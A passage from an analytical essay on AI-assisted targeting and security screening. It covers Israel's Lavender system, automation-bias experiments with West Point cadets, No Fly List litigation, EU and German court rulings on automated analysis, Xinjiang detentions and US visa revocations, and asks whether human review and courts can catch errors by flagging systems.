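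A tattoo and a piece of clothing therefore added up to 8. If all the points came from symbols and associations, the officer had to consult a supervisor and the agency's lawyers before deciding, but this requirement no longer applied once any points came from another category. If a police report named a man as a member because of his tattoo, the tattoo and the report together scored 8, although both rested on the same observation. A supervisor had to sign every form but might not have known where the police report got its information.

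The points for tattoos assume that the gang has identifying tattoos. Three specialists disputed this in sworn statements for the people challenging the removals (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025). Rebecca Hanson, a sociologist who has interviewed more than 200 Venezuelan police officers, said that the gang has no shared tattoos, hand signs or typical dress. Andrés Antillano, a criminologist in Caracas, agreed that no graphic symbol identifies its members. Steven Dudley of the research organisation InSight Crime called the gang dangerous but said that, unlike some other gangs, it does not use tattoos.

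The government's documents were inconsistent. According to Hanson, a bulletin from the Chicago office of Homeland Security Investigations treated a Chicago Bulls jersey as a sign of membership. An October 2023 Border Patrol bulletin in the same court filing said that Bulls clothing, clocks and rose tattoos were typical of Venezuelan culture and not definite signs of membership. But it listed other tattoos as possible signs, including the phrase "Real Hasta la Muerte", which Hanson identified as the title of a popular album by a Puerto Rican rapper.

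Aspen Public Radio (2025) reported that the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, defended the "litany of criteria" that officials used to identify the men as foreign terrorists. The government had removed 137 men under the act, and an immigration official conceded that some had no criminal record. A man without a record could still have been a member. Several of the criteria, such as admitting membership, are also plainly relevant, and the form doesn't show how many men reached 8 points on those and how many on tattoos.

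To justify the weights, officials would need to know how much more common each sign is among members than among similar people who are not members. If 20 percent of members and 20 percent of other young Venezuelan men have a crown tattoo, it should score zero. The form includes no such figures and no error rate. A low score could not clear anyone either, because a footnote says that 5 points or fewer is not a finding that the person is not an "alien enemy". When the Justice Department revised the guidance in April 2025, it gave people time to challenge their removal in court but kept the same thresholds.

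Because the form was readable, its critics were able to tell a court, within two weeks of the original memo's date, which lines they thought were wrong and why. If officials had instead trained a neural network on officers' past decisions, it could have learned to rely on the same tattoos, but the critics would have had no specific line to challenge.

### Testing instead of explaining

A good test record may matter more than explanations or readable rules, since explanations can mislead and readable rules can be wrong. The philosopher Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that trust doesn't require transparency. People trust colleagues whose minds they can't inspect, and soldiers work with dogs whose behaviour they can't fully explain. If an opaque military system keeps working as intended under many different test conditions, its users have good grounds to consider it capable and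 reliable. Wood adds that a wrong explanation may damage trust more than no explanation, because without one it is at least clear to users that they must judge some things for themselves.

Human judgement is also opaque, and people often sincerely give reasons that were not what moved them. Müller notes the related complaint that critics hold machines to a double standard, but also that people demand much more justification when the stakes are high. A human analyst can be cross-examined and can go to prison for lying under oath. But an investigator can run the trader's phone record through a program many times and change only his nationality. The same test wouldn't work on an analyst, who would remember the record from the first time. In this respect opaque software can be easier to check than a person, provided that the agency has kept the model and the data.

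Wood's argument depends on whether adequate tests are possible. They are possible for a sniffer dog, because a trainer can hide explosives in 20 of 100 suitcases and count the dog's mistakes, and an airport officer can open the suitcase the dog picks out. People can also test software that finds vehicles in drone footage by labelling the vehicles themselves and comparing the results. Wood and Rebera describe a system that flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a human who corrects the error after seeing on video that he has no weapon. The human can correct it because the video shows whether the man is armed, but video would not show whether a trader with two SIM cards carries messages for al-Qaeda.

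An agency is unlikely to know of enough real threats to test predictions of that kind adequately. Test results can also go out of date quickly. Couriers who learn that SIM swaps attract attention will stop swapping, and Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain a model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the last version. When Maven switched from Claude to Grok, Claude's test results could not show how often Grok would make mistakes.

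One US Senate proposal would require AI systems for the use of force to make no more errors than trained human operators. This standard is sensible for recognising tanks, where testers can measure both error rates, but nobody knows either rate for identifying couriers. Just Security observes that the Senate's proposals on military AI mostly call for testing but give little guidance on what a successful test should demonstrate.

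So the argument is strong for systems whose answers someone can verify, but weak for predictions about a person's loyalties or intentions, which are common in counterterrorism. Even good tests measure how often a system is wrong, not whether it is wrong about a particular man. Suppose the trader bought his phone second-hand, and the SIM swaps in the record belong to its previous owner. A low error rate would not reveal this, but an explanation that named the SIM swaps could, if an officer then asked him when he bought the phone.

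## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

A reviewer *checks* an output by comparing it with information the software didn't have, as when an officer asks the flagged spare-parts trader when he bought his phone. *Approving* the output only requires the officer to give the consent the procedure requires, which can take a signature and a few seconds. A reviewer who finds an error also needs the power to *stop* the action, and won't have it if the name has already gone to another agency.

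An analyst can open the reports behind a prediction but usually can't cancel a strike, while the commander who can cancel it may see only a summary. The Washington Post described this division in Israeli military intelligence in a December 2024 investigation, which the NZ Herald republished. Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. A former senior official doubted that the person preparing the report always knew.

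### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when the available evidence should have led the person to reject it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish acting on a wrong recommendation from failing to act because the system raised no alarm. An analyst who relies on software to mark civilians in drone video, for example, may stop looking for the ones it misses. People also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, when they reject correct machine advice in favour of their own worse judgement.

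On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own mistaken judgement. The US Navy's investigation found that the system had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending towards the ship. Humans made the final decision, so a rule requiring them to do so would not have saved the passengers.

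Anyone checking whether review helps has to know which outputs the reviewers rejected, not just how many. Suppose a system names 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If a reviewer rejects 50 at random, about 5 of those will be errors, leaving about 95 errors among 950 targets, which is still 10 percent. If a more careful reviewer rejects 60 of the errors and 45 of the correct targets, 40 errors will remain among 895 targets, or 4.5 percent.

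### Lavender's list

Nobody has published counts like these for Lavender, a system Israel has reportedly used to identify targets in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) gave the first account of it, based on six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of AI targeting in the war. They said that in the first weeks the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, along with their homes, for possible air strikes. The army let officers adopt these lists without examining the raw intelligence or why the system had selected each person.

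One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) quotes the officer as having had "zero added value as a human". It explains that reviewers assumed that any woman on the list was there by mistake and that the men were listed correctly.

Human Rights Watch (2024) pieced together how the software probably works. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, gave a presentation about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The tool uses *positive-unlabelled learning*, which starts with people the military already suspects and searches a much larger, unclassified group for people who resemble them. Each person gets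 a score, and officers reportedly set the threshold.

The group used to train Lavender seems to have included people who were not fighters. Fortune (2024) reports that the training data covered some Palestinian civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender, quoted by GZERO Media, said that some of the data came from the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whose staff do not count as militants. If a ministry clerk is labelled as a militant, the software will look for other people who live and communicate like ministry clerks.

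The signs that the system treated as suspicious may also have become less reliable during the war. Changing phones or addresses often could raise a person's score. On October 13, 2023, Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave. Within days a new address was no longer unusual, and outsiders don't know whether the engineers adjusted the software to account for this.

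The officers said that Lavender made errors in about 10 percent of cases. According to Ynet, the intelligence unit estimated 90 percent accuracy by checking a random sample of the system's predictions, and the military then approved extensive use. Random sampling is in principle a good way to estimate the positive predictive value. An error rate of 10 percent across the whole list would mean that 3,700 people were wrongly listed. If the sample had contained 300 people and 30 errors, the usual 95 percent interval would run from about 7 to 14 percent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,200 people.

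How the people checking the sample defined a militant probably matters more than sampling error. If they used the same broad definition as the people who chose the training data, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a correct identification. The result also applies only to the threshold in use when the unit drew the sample, because a lower threshold would flag more people, with weaker scores.

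Checking the target's sex would have removed few of these errors. If 370 of the 3,700 people wrongly on the list were women, deleting them would leave 3,330 errors among 36,630 names, reducing the error rate from 10 percent to 9.1 percent.

### What the military denies and what later reporting found

In a statement to The Guardian, Israel's military, the IDF, denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to be attacked. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition.

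The military's denial that it tries to predict who is a terrorist is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation. Three people familiar with the systems also told the Washington Post that Lavender scores how likely a person is to belong to a militant group. The statement about directives could be entirely true even if some units skip the examination that the directives require. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

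The Washington Post's reporting partly contradicts and partly supports the first account. According to the NZ Herald version, vetting a recommendation from Lavender or from the Gospel, a related system that mainly proposes buildings and other sites, took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, the military required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but it cut this to one when the war began. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person thought it reasonable to halve the work in wartime, but added that "they sometimes cut all the work".

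| Question | First account, April 2024 | Washington Post, December 2024 | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | An AI system that marks suspected militants | Software that scores likely membership | A database that cross-references sources |
| How long did a review take? | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | Three minutes to five hours | Gives no figure |
| What evidence did reviewers need? | Often only that the target was male | One human source instead of two; at times only that the target was male | An independent examination of every target |
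| How often was it wrong? | About 10 percent of cases | Gives no rate; reports internal doubts about accuracy | Gives no rate; says such tools made targeting more accurate |

Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation for their view that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. The investigation supports only the narrower conclusion that not all reviews were that short. It does not rule out such short reviews, because a reviewer can confirm that a target is male in a few seconds.

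Some of the extra checks also confirmed a target's identity without establishing whether he should be a target. Soldiers used face recognition to compare photographs of people in their homes with pictures in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed the man was still an active member of the group.

The documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, revived the dispute in September 2026. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the first account, co-directed the film, so it is less independent of that account than the Post's work. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the military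 called the film riddled with factual errors and again denied letting AI select targets.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection. It is reasonably well established that Lavender scored people and that the military relaxed its corroboration rule. How common the shortest reviews were and how many people the military attacked after one are still contested. No outsider has audited the sampled accuracy figure.

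### Cadets and aircraft

Experiments can measure how often people follow wrong advice, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers told them either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing or that it was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at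 random.

The paper gives two different figures for how often people changed their answers and two for how often they followed wrong AI advice.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice (descriptive tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after advice (comparison of conditions) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
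| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where that advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The paper doesn't explain why the first two rows differ, but in both, cadets switched about 60 percent as often as the public. The last two rows have different denominators. Judging by the number of trials, the 3.9 percent (20 of 516) includes rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The 8.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 percent) is therefore the better estimate of how often cadets follow the AI when it is wrong.

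The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. The counts don't support that conclusion well. Among cadets the figure is 229 of 516 trials, but the advice should have been correct in only about 258 of them, so cadets would have had to reject correct advice almost nine times in ten. More likely, the 229 include many trials in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice and there was nothing to change.

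Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent), while this belief made little difference among the public. This suggests that trained people will use information about a system's test record if they get it. They will also trust a false claim about testing, since the "tested" advisers in this experiment were no more accurate than the others.

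Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but they did not test this. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice compared with the public's 52 percent, though the gap in results remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores. No participant was making a real life-or-death decision, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes, far less than a shift in a targeting cell.

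The advice in the West Point study was also wrong about half the time. A reviewer whose system is right in 99 cases out of 100 may stop checking its advice. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. The West Point result could therefore understate automation bias among reviewers of a more accurate system.

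### Simulated decisions to kill

The earlier paper *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) found much more deference. In two experiments, participants who were not soldiers briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to classify one of the images without its mark and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, which made them substantially less accurate. They could check the robot's answer only against a fading memory of the image, whereas participants in the aircraft test had a guide to the features that mattered.

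For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

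This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's. But the comparison measures only how often participants approved strikes, and approving fewer of the machine's targets doesn't reduce the error rate unless the rejected targets are wrong more often than the approved ones. For the same reason, it isn't clear that reducing aversion to the software is an improvement, since doing so helps if the software is better than the human officers and does harm if it is worse.

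People may also ignore a system altogether. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and concluded that researchers shouldn't assume people consider an AI tool's data at all. In a signal detection task with 127 people, Wickens (2025) found that participants fell furthest short of the best possible use of an aid when it was most reliable.

The experiments give conflicting results about which mistake is more common, and the task seems to matter a lot. They also don't reproduce the situation the Lavender sources describe, in which the army had approved the lists in advance. Kahn and colleagues note that if senior officers write standard procedures that tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those officers. An analyst under such orders could privately doubt every name and still approve each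 one in 20 seconds.

### Fourteen minutes per target

The time available for each review depends on the number of reviewers, the hours they work and the number of targets. If 20 people each work 12 hours and have to review 1,000 targets in a day, they have:

20 × 12 × 60 / 1,000 = 14.4 minutes per target

If two people must examine each target separately, each person has 7.2 minutes per target. If a proper check takes two hours, the team can check only 120 of the 1,000 targets. Checking all of them would take 167 people.

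A team of 20 is realistic. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 support staff. If 2,000 people shared the same 1,000 targets, they would have 24 working hours for each. The comparison shows how many fewer people now see the evidence, but it doesn't measure lost scrutiny, because the older staff did much besides reviewing targets.

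The Pentagon's AI chief said US forces attacked 2,000 targets with Grok's help in the first four days of the 2026 war with Iran. At 500 targets a day, the same team of 20 would have about 29 minutes for each. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement can become a formality when AI systems produce recommendations faster than people can question them. But in a war between states, air forces can prepare attacks on radar stations and missile bases months ahead, so the pace of the strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing them. There is much less time to prepare strikes on suspected militants who move house every few weeks.

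The pace of strikes in Gaza doesn't by itself prove that reviews were superficial. Ben Daniel (2026) recounts in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the Israeli army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by November 10, 2023, 35 days into the war, or about 430 a day. The military's target centre had some 300 soldiers working around the clock. If only 30 of them had reviewed targets for 12 hours a day, they would have had about 50 minutes for each target. If they had instead reviewed Lavender's 37,000 names over the same 35 days, they would have had 20 minutes for each name. Urgent requests surely came in bursts, and the staff had other work. Even so, if 20-second reviews were routine, the army's rules and priorities explain them better than a shortage of people does.

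In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200 complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Shereshevsky, writing with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, argues that the bottleneck was useful because it limited attacks on lawful targets, which the laws of war permit but don't require. A human-led process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. Even if reviewers approved every target correctly, they could still allow far more destruction than before.

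Shereshevsky describes this argument as theoretical and leaves open whether armies would bomb less without AI. One exchange suggests that a shortage of targets might not have restrained Israel's government. Ben Daniel repeats an Israeli newspaper's account that the army's chief told the cabinet two days into the war that he did not have 5,000 approved targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly replied, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings.

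### What a useful review requires

A reviewer can catch errors only with evidence that could contradict the system, and this condition has the best support. European staff discard most passenger flags, partly because a birth date can show that the system flagged the wrong person. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the rounds where participants could verify the answer, because it is unfair to blame people for following advice they couldn't check. The Israeli rule requiring two human sources also gave reviewers a way to check the system, provided that neither source was repeating the other.

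Reviewers need time to read the evidence, and nobody can compare a prediction with several intelligence reports in 20 seconds. But these experiments do not show how many errors people catch in ten minutes compared with an hour, so there is no basis for a universal minimum review time. Extra time may not help an analyst who has only the system's own output to review.

The evidence on reviewers' competence is only suggestive. The cadets' results fit the idea that training helps, but the researchers matched the two groups only on age and education. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults found that automation bias was worst among people with a little knowledge of AI, so a short course could conceivably make reviewers worse. Reviewers also need to know the subject. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the Israeli software could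 not tell those conversations from ones about fruit. A reviewer without good Arabic couldn't either. According to the NZ Herald version of the Post's investigation, Unit 8200 had nevertheless cut its Arabic specialists while it hired engineers.

The case for letting reviewers refuse a strike is mostly logical, because finding an error saves nobody if the strike goes ahead. The Israeli military says that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, which gives that officer formal authority. Former commanders critical of the unit's turn to AI told the Post that junior analysts could once take warnings straight to senior commanders, but that this culture had eroded. They recalled an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaching the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders before October 7. Their example concerns a missed warning, but an analyst trying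 to cancel a strike would face the same obstacle.

The authority to reject targets is worth little if using it harms a reviewer's career. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynet described constant pressure to provide more targets. In a unit that counts approved targets as output, each refusal looks like lost production, while a wrong approval harms someone in Gaza whom the reviewer will never meet. The West Point cadets could reject advice without harming themselves, so their results can't show how many of them would have refused a commander who wanted more targets.

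## What can the person affected, or a court, find out?

The spare-parts trader can explain his SIM swaps better than any analyst reviewing his file. If nobody asks him, he has to challenge the flag himself. To do that, he needs to know that the flag exists, the reasons for it, enough of the evidence to answer those reasons, and a judge who can test the agency's claims.

Secrecy can stop him at any of these steps. He can't contest a flag he doesn't know about. If the agency gives only a vague reason, he has to guess what to rebut, and if it withholds the phone record, he can't point out that the phone's previous owner made the suspicious trips. Even a judge who sees the whole file may hear only the agency's account of it.

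### Proving that one is on a secret list

Ahmad Zaidan, the journalist whom SKYNET flagged, and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American reporter in Syria, sued the US government in March 2017. They believed they were on a "kill list" of people the government had approved for lethal strikes. To sue in a US federal court, a person needs *standing*, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy.

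In *Zaidan v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let Zaidan cite the leaked SKYNET material over the government's objection. But it dismissed his claim in 2018 because he had not alleged that the United States had targeted anyone on the SKYNET list. The judge was right that the leak doesn't connect SKYNET to a kill list, but any proof of a connection would be in the government's classified records.

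Kareem had more evidence. He had narrowly escaped five aerial attacks within three months in 2016, including one by a drone-launched Hellfire missile that destroyed his team's vehicle. The judge found his claim plausible and let part of it proceed. Kareem then asked whether the government had targeted him and on what basis. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read classified declarations that Kareem could not see, then dismissed the case in a second *Zaidan v. Trump* opinion (2019). At the appeal hearing, Judge Patricia Millett said the government was claiming it could "unilaterally decide to kill U.S. citizens", according to ABA Journal's *US can kill its own citizens without review*.

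The appeals court did not decide that question. Judge Henderson (2021), in *Kareem v. Haspel*, wrote that Kareem lacked standing too, because his complaint did not plausibly show that the strikes were American or aimed at him. Several governments and armed groups were fighting around Idlib and Aleppo that summer, so a reporter there could have been near five explosions without being a target. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case and gave no reason, according to the legal charity Reprieve.

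The doubt about who fired is reasonable, but Kareem had to make his case plausible before a court would order answers from the government, which knew whether it had fired. No court said whether either man was on a list.

### What the No Fly List letters reveal

People on the US No Fly List at least find out at the airport that they are listed. Agencies nominate people for the list, and the listings are human predictions rather than AI output. But they raise the same problem, because the state restricts people for what they might do.

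Until 2015, a traveller who complained got a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that he was on the US No Fly List (Judge Fisher, *Kashem v. Barr*, 2019). Ten people sued in 2010 in the same case, then called *Latif*. A district court ruled in 2014 that the procedure was unconstitutional, and the government changed it. A US citizen whom an airline turns away can now learn that he is on the list and which criterion he supposedly meets, and he sometimes receives a summary of the reasons.

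Four of the plaintiffs were still on the list when the appeals court ruled. The government had given three of them fairly specific allegations, such as weapons training in Somalia, but told the fourth only that it had "concerns about the nature and purpose" of his trip to Yemen in 2010. He could describe the trip, but he could not know which meeting or message he needed to explain.

Fisher held that the government may withhold a reason only if it is classified, it truly affects national security, and no reasonable measure could reduce the unfairness. Examples of such measures are an unclassified summary or access for a lawyer with security clearance. Judges must ask what the government withheld and why. After reading the classified files, the panel decided that the government had treated these four men fairly enough, or that any error had made no difference. None of the four had submitted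 evidence with his reply.

Even the official who makes the final decision may see only part of the file. The ACLU's *Plaintiff-Appellants' Excerpts of Record* (2017) includes a sworn statement by Timothy Groh, then a deputy director of the Terrorist Screening Center, which manages the list. The center sends a recommendation to the head of the TSA, who makes the final decision. Groh explained that the recommendation contains any material information but not necessarily everything in the center's files. The agency that supplied a piece of intelligence decides whether the traveller may see it, and neither the center nor the TSA can overrule that agency.

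The government has also tried to end lawsuits by taking the plaintiff off the No Fly List. In its 2023 petition to the Supreme Court in *FBI v. Fikre*, the Department of Justice argued that a man's case was moot, leaving nothing for a court to decide, because the government had promised not to relist him based on the information it currently had. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2024. If it had agreed, people could have regained the right to fly without a ruling on whether their listing was sound.

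### Predictions without an error rate

The No Fly List plaintiffs also challenged the predictions themselves, using two expert statements from 2015 that are reproduced in the ACLU's volume. James Austin, a sociologist who designs risk assessments for prisons and parole boards, explained that different assessors using a method must reach the same conclusion about the same person, and that the conclusions must prove accurate. He expected the list to fail the first requirement because each agency applies the criteria itself. On the second, he knew of no accepted method for identifying people who have never committed terrorism but will.

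Austin compared the no-fly list with how prisons try to identify inmates who might commit sexual assault. Because such assaults are rare, many of the predictions are wrong, so staff watch the "potential predators" more closely but don't take away their jobs or privileges. A flight ban with no end date is a much more severe restriction than closer monitoring.

Marc Sageman, a forensic psychiatrist and former CIA officer, found no sign that the government had estimated an error rate or used a control group of similar people who did not turn violent. SKYNET's analysts had much the same gap, since their random sample of phones contained few innocent people who lived like couriers. Sageman himself had compared more than 300 people who carried out political violence in France and England with peers who had come under suspicion but never attacked anyone. He found no reliable warning signs except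 in the last day or two before an attack, when attackers did things like acquiring explosives.

In its *Redacted Public Brief for Appellees* (2018), the government replied that due process does not forbid predictive judgments. Fisher agreed that prediction is common in law, as when courts detain juveniles before trial because they might offend again. He mentioned the two experts in a footnote but did not decide whether they were right. He also accepted reasonable suspicion as the standard, although the plaintiffs had objected that it allows the government to list someone it thinks is *probably not* a threat. He held that a challenge to the substance of a listing had to go through a separate review of the TSA's order. After nine years of litigation, travellers were receiving better letters but still had not been given an error rate.

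The experts' criticism is weaker when the government has evidence of a particular act. If a man trained with a militia linked to al-Shabaab, the case against him doesn't depend on a profile of future terrorists. The criticism matters most when the evidence is a pattern of lawful behaviour, which is also what most flagging software searches for.

### Challenging the law instead of the flag

In the two leading European cases, people challenged the laws that allowed the screening, so they did not have to prove that a system had flagged them, the requirement that stopped Zaidan's case.

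The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the EU directive on air passenger data. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, upheld the directive in 2022 but read it narrowly. One limit, according to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), is that a state can't collect data on all flights within the EU unless it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.

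The ruling also restricts AI. The directive requires screening criteria to be "pre-determined". *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a legal analysis, explains that the court took this word to exclude self-learning systems that can change the assessment "without human intervention or review". If software can reweight its own criteria during use, the criteria it ends up applying were not determined in advance.

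The court's other reason was that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the human reviewer can't check the match properly. The passenger may also lose the right to an effective remedy, because he can't show that the result was discriminatory. The court therefore required that passengers be able to understand how the criteria and programs work well enough to decide whether to sue. The agency may keep the criteria themselves secret at that stage. But in a lawsuit, the judge must be able to examine them, and so must the passenger unless state security prevents it.

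It is debatable how much machine learning the ruling prohibits. Engineers could train a neural network on old bookings, freeze it and have an official approve it. Read literally, the ban doesn't cover such a network, because it can't change itself. But its flags would be just as hard to explain as those of a network that keeps learning, and the court's argument about remedies applies to both. Some lawyers therefore read the ruling as a ban on machine learning in practice.

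Belgium's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the Belgian law in 2023. Screening by fixed patterns continues, including in Germany.

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) summarises its ruling on two state laws that let police link their databases and search them for connections. Police in Hesse did this thousands of times a year on a platform called hessenDATA, while police in Hamburg had not yet started. The court found both laws unconstitutional because they allowed far-reaching analysis without an *identifiable danger*, which roughly means concrete signs of a particular threat.

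The judges considered an analysis more intrusive if it was more likely to be wrong or to discriminate, and if its connections were harder to retrace. The laws set no limits on method, so police could have used self-learning systems or had software rate how dangerous people are. Innocent people whose details were in the files for some other reason could have become suspects. The court judged what the laws permitted, even though the technology for unlimited analysis did not exist yet, so its ruling did not depend on how often hessenDATA was wrong.

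Hesse could keep using its law until September 30, 2023, under stricter conditions, including a written explanation for each analysis. It then passed a new version. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister announced plans for a law to cover the state's own analysis system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). That law followed in 2024. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil liberties group that describes its victory in the Hamburg case in *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*, filed a complaint against the Bavarian law in July 2025. The ruling has therefore led states to write more detailed laws, and police still use the software.

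### Detention in Xinjiang

People flagged by Xinjiang's IJOP platform have no comparable court to turn to. Officials can detain them without a criminal trial, and outsiders learn the reasons for individual detentions mainly through leaks. In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The recorded reasons included reciting the Quran without permission, repeatedly switching off a phone and being "generally untrustworthy". Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform had flagged the vast majority of the detainees for lawful, non-violent behaviour.

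One woman, "Ms. T", was on the list for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister.

An independent judge could have ordered the same simple check, but it would have freed Ms. T only if the rule allowed for an innocent explanation. The calls were real, and the authorities treated any call from abroad as suspicious, even one from her sister. She could have contested a mistake in her phone record, but not that policy. She also could not have offered any fact to disprove that she was "generally untrustworthy".

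### How officials found the students

American courts have learned far more about the visa revocations that began in March 2025. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and other groups sued that month. According to a case analysis by Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025), they argued that "Catch and Revoke" used AI to flag speech critical of Israel.

*Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises what the nine-day trial established. Homeland security officials told a team of analysts to review about 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5 percent of the names. Nobody told the senior official in charge, Peter Hatch, what "supporting terrorist organizations"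 meant. The reports on the arrested students did not rely on violence or on material support for terrorist groups.

Hatch testified that his office had worked in its usual way. According to First Amendment Watch, he said that the procedure dated back to at least 2019 and that investigators dropped most leads when they found no ties to protests. Discarding more than 95 percent of the names doesn't show that the review was careful, because the analysts were selecting people who had protested, which doesn't test whether someone supports terrorism. Decisions also came quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Landmark Trial Ends with Court's Ruling to Come* notes that immigration officials referred the protest leader Mahmoud Khalil's case to the State Department only one day before his arrest.

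The Massachusetts judge ruled in September 2025 that the policy violated the First Amendment. In January 2026 he ordered the administration to stop arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizen members of two academic associations over pro-Palestinian advocacy, according to AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars* (2026). The case was still before an appeals court in August (ACLU of Maine, *AAUP v. Rubio*). On August 28 the California court held that the visa and deportation provisions themselves are unconstitutional when the government uses them against protected speech.

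Much less is known about the AI. The findings on the 5,000 names describe a website and a team of analysts, but don't show that software picked out any of the arrested students. In a separate suit, the *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) from the EFF, a digital rights group, alleges that the government uses AI to monitor noncitizens' online speech for disfavoured views. No court has yet tested that allegation at trial.

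Neither court needed to know how accurate the software was, because if the government may not punish an opinion, identifying that opinion correctly does not justify the punishment. Accuracy would matter to a student who lost a visa over a post that somebody else had written. To contest the decision on that ground, the student would first have to learn which post it was based on.

### Summaries, special advocates and the ombudsperson

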